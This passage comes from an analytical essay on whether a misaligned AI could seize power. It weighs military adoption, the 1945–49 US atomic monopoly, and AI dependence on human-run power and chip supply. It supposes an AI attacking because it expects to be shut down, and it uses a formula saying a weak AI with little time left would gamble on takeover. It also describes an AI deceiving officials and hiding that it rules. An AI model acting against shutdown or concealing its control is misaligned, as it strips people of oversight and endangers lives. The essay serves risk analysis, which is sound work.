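Steckler's evidence about today's equipment is strong, and it makes a military takeover within the next few months hard to imagine. His argument from slow adoption is weaker, because all his examples come from an institution that wasn't losing a war. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024. Those drones still needed pilots, but an army under that much pressure might also accept autonomous ones. No detailed reply to Steckler seems to have appeared by early December 2026. However, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed a related claim, that safety worries would keep people from using advanced AI for a long time, perhaps decades.

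An AI could also decide where a helicopter goes without flying it. Steckler's pilots would have flown where they were ordered, relying on maps and intelligence reports they couldn't check. Armies could give the work of preparing such orders, maps and reports to AI much sooner than they could replace their helicopters. The AI would then have influence over human soldiers without controlling any weapons, though officers could still question or refuse strange orders.

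The number of obstacles may also matter less than Steckler thinks, because an AI that is good enough to deceive a company's security team is probably also better than average at deceiving generals. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Now suppose they all depend on how capable the AI is, with a 50% chance that it can succeed at each step nine times in ten and a 50% chance that it succeeds only one time in ten. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is about 30%.

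Even a very capable AI would be attempting something it had never done before. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, argues that a military AI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, especially when it was new. It adds that leaders who outwitted their enemies in the past usually took risks, and nobody could have known in advance whether those risks were wise. A superintelligence might judge such risks better than a human general, but it couldn't find out which of its plans for a world war worked before fighting one.

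### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Despite this monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet made, the country did not come to dominate the world.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, even though it knew how to make them. It had nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in the middle of 1948, when only about 30 of its aircraft could carry them. Each bomb took a team of several dozen people about two days to assemble. Many scientists had gone home after the war, and the plutonium reactors were wearing out, so the operators shut one of the three down for two years to preserve it.

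In May 1949 an American military committee studied what would happen if the Air Force dropped 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the 27 million the Soviet Union had lost in winning the Second World War, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee judged that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

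The threat of the bomb didn't make others obey either. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Stalin evidently thought the Americans would not use their bombs over such things, and they didn't.

The shortage of bombs didn't last. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand and the Soviet Union roughly a hundred, and the United States probably had a better chance of winning a nuclear war than during its monopoly. It still didn't attack, and in 1954 the government formally ruled out preventive war. By then, scruples and the prospect of losing its own cities held the United States back.

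One member of Grace's reading group argued that an AI might lack this restraint. If the United States had had a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed, it would probably not have attacked, but an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might have. We can put this more exactly. Let winning be worth 1 to the attacker, losing 0, and leaving things as they are s. An attack that succeeds with probability p is then worth making only if

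p > s

For a safe and prosperous country, s might be 0.95, so it would attack only if it were almost certain to win. For an AI that expects its developer to shut it down next month, s might be 0.1, so even an 11% chance of winning would be enough for it to attack. An AI that expects to grow stronger over time also has a high s, so it would wait. The most dangerous AI may therefore be one that is fairly weak and has little time left.

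An AI might also escape the shortage of weapons if it had automated factories, or if its main weapon were software, which it could copy easily. Another problem from the American nuclear monopoly would be harder to avoid. Grace pointed out that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, a small group of the people involved could hardly have done so. The physicists who designed the bomb never controlled it, because the army owned the factories, the aircraft and the bombs. An AI company might likewise not control the system it builds.

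### Who would keep the power on

An AI that defeated every army would still need electricity. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described physical machines and infrastructure as the main limit on an AI's influence once it can do every kind of mental work. People currently deliver the fuel, repair the power lines, restart failed plants and replace broken parts. If they stopped, most data centers would have backup fuel for a few days at best.

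Chips would last longer than the power supply. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. An AI that destroyed human society would therefore need machines that could run a power supply within days, but it would have years to get a chip factory working.

Those years might not be enough. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) argues from experience of building electronics that hardware is full of problems that intelligence doesn't remove. Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and shipping from China takes three weeks. Making a chip takes three months even in a factory that already works. geohot concludes that "you cannot take over the world with tokens." This is a good argument if the AI has to rebuild the chip industry by itself, but it is less convincing if the AI leaves the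 industry's workers in their jobs.

An AI could wait until robots can maintain everything it needs. That would delay an open takeover by years and give people time to notice the AI's intentions if it revealed them. Or it could try to rule people without replacing them. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India with a mostly Indian army. They needed Indian clerks, soldiers and railway workers to cooperate, and for a long time they achieved this by paying them, playing groups against each other, and using force when those methods failed. British rule became much harder to sustain once enough Indians refused to cooperate.

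Workers in power plants could also refuse to work for an AI, but they need electricity too. Cutting off the AI's power might also cut off water pumps and hospitals, and by then much of the economy might depend on the AI itself. Each side could do the other great harm, which might lead to a long standoff or to a bargain that gradually came to favor the AI as it got more robots.

Such an AI would have little reason to announce that it was in charge. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions cannot change what happens, from the later moment when AIs have visibly taken over. While an AI still needed people to run its power plants, it might prefer them to believe they worked for their own government.

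Dependence on people restrains an AI only if it wants to survive and understands what it needs. An AI that made a mistake or followed a reckless owner's orders could still cause a catastrophe, even with no prospect of ruling afterwards. Christiano's estimates reflect this difference. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance, twice his figure for a takeover, that within a year misaligned AI will keep people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage.

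Steckler, who thinks a takeover is unlikely, agrees that poorly controlled AI in military systems is a large and present threat. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Scharre asked Rodriguez what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. Even an AI that wasn't seeking power could have started a nuclear war if it had relied on the sensors.
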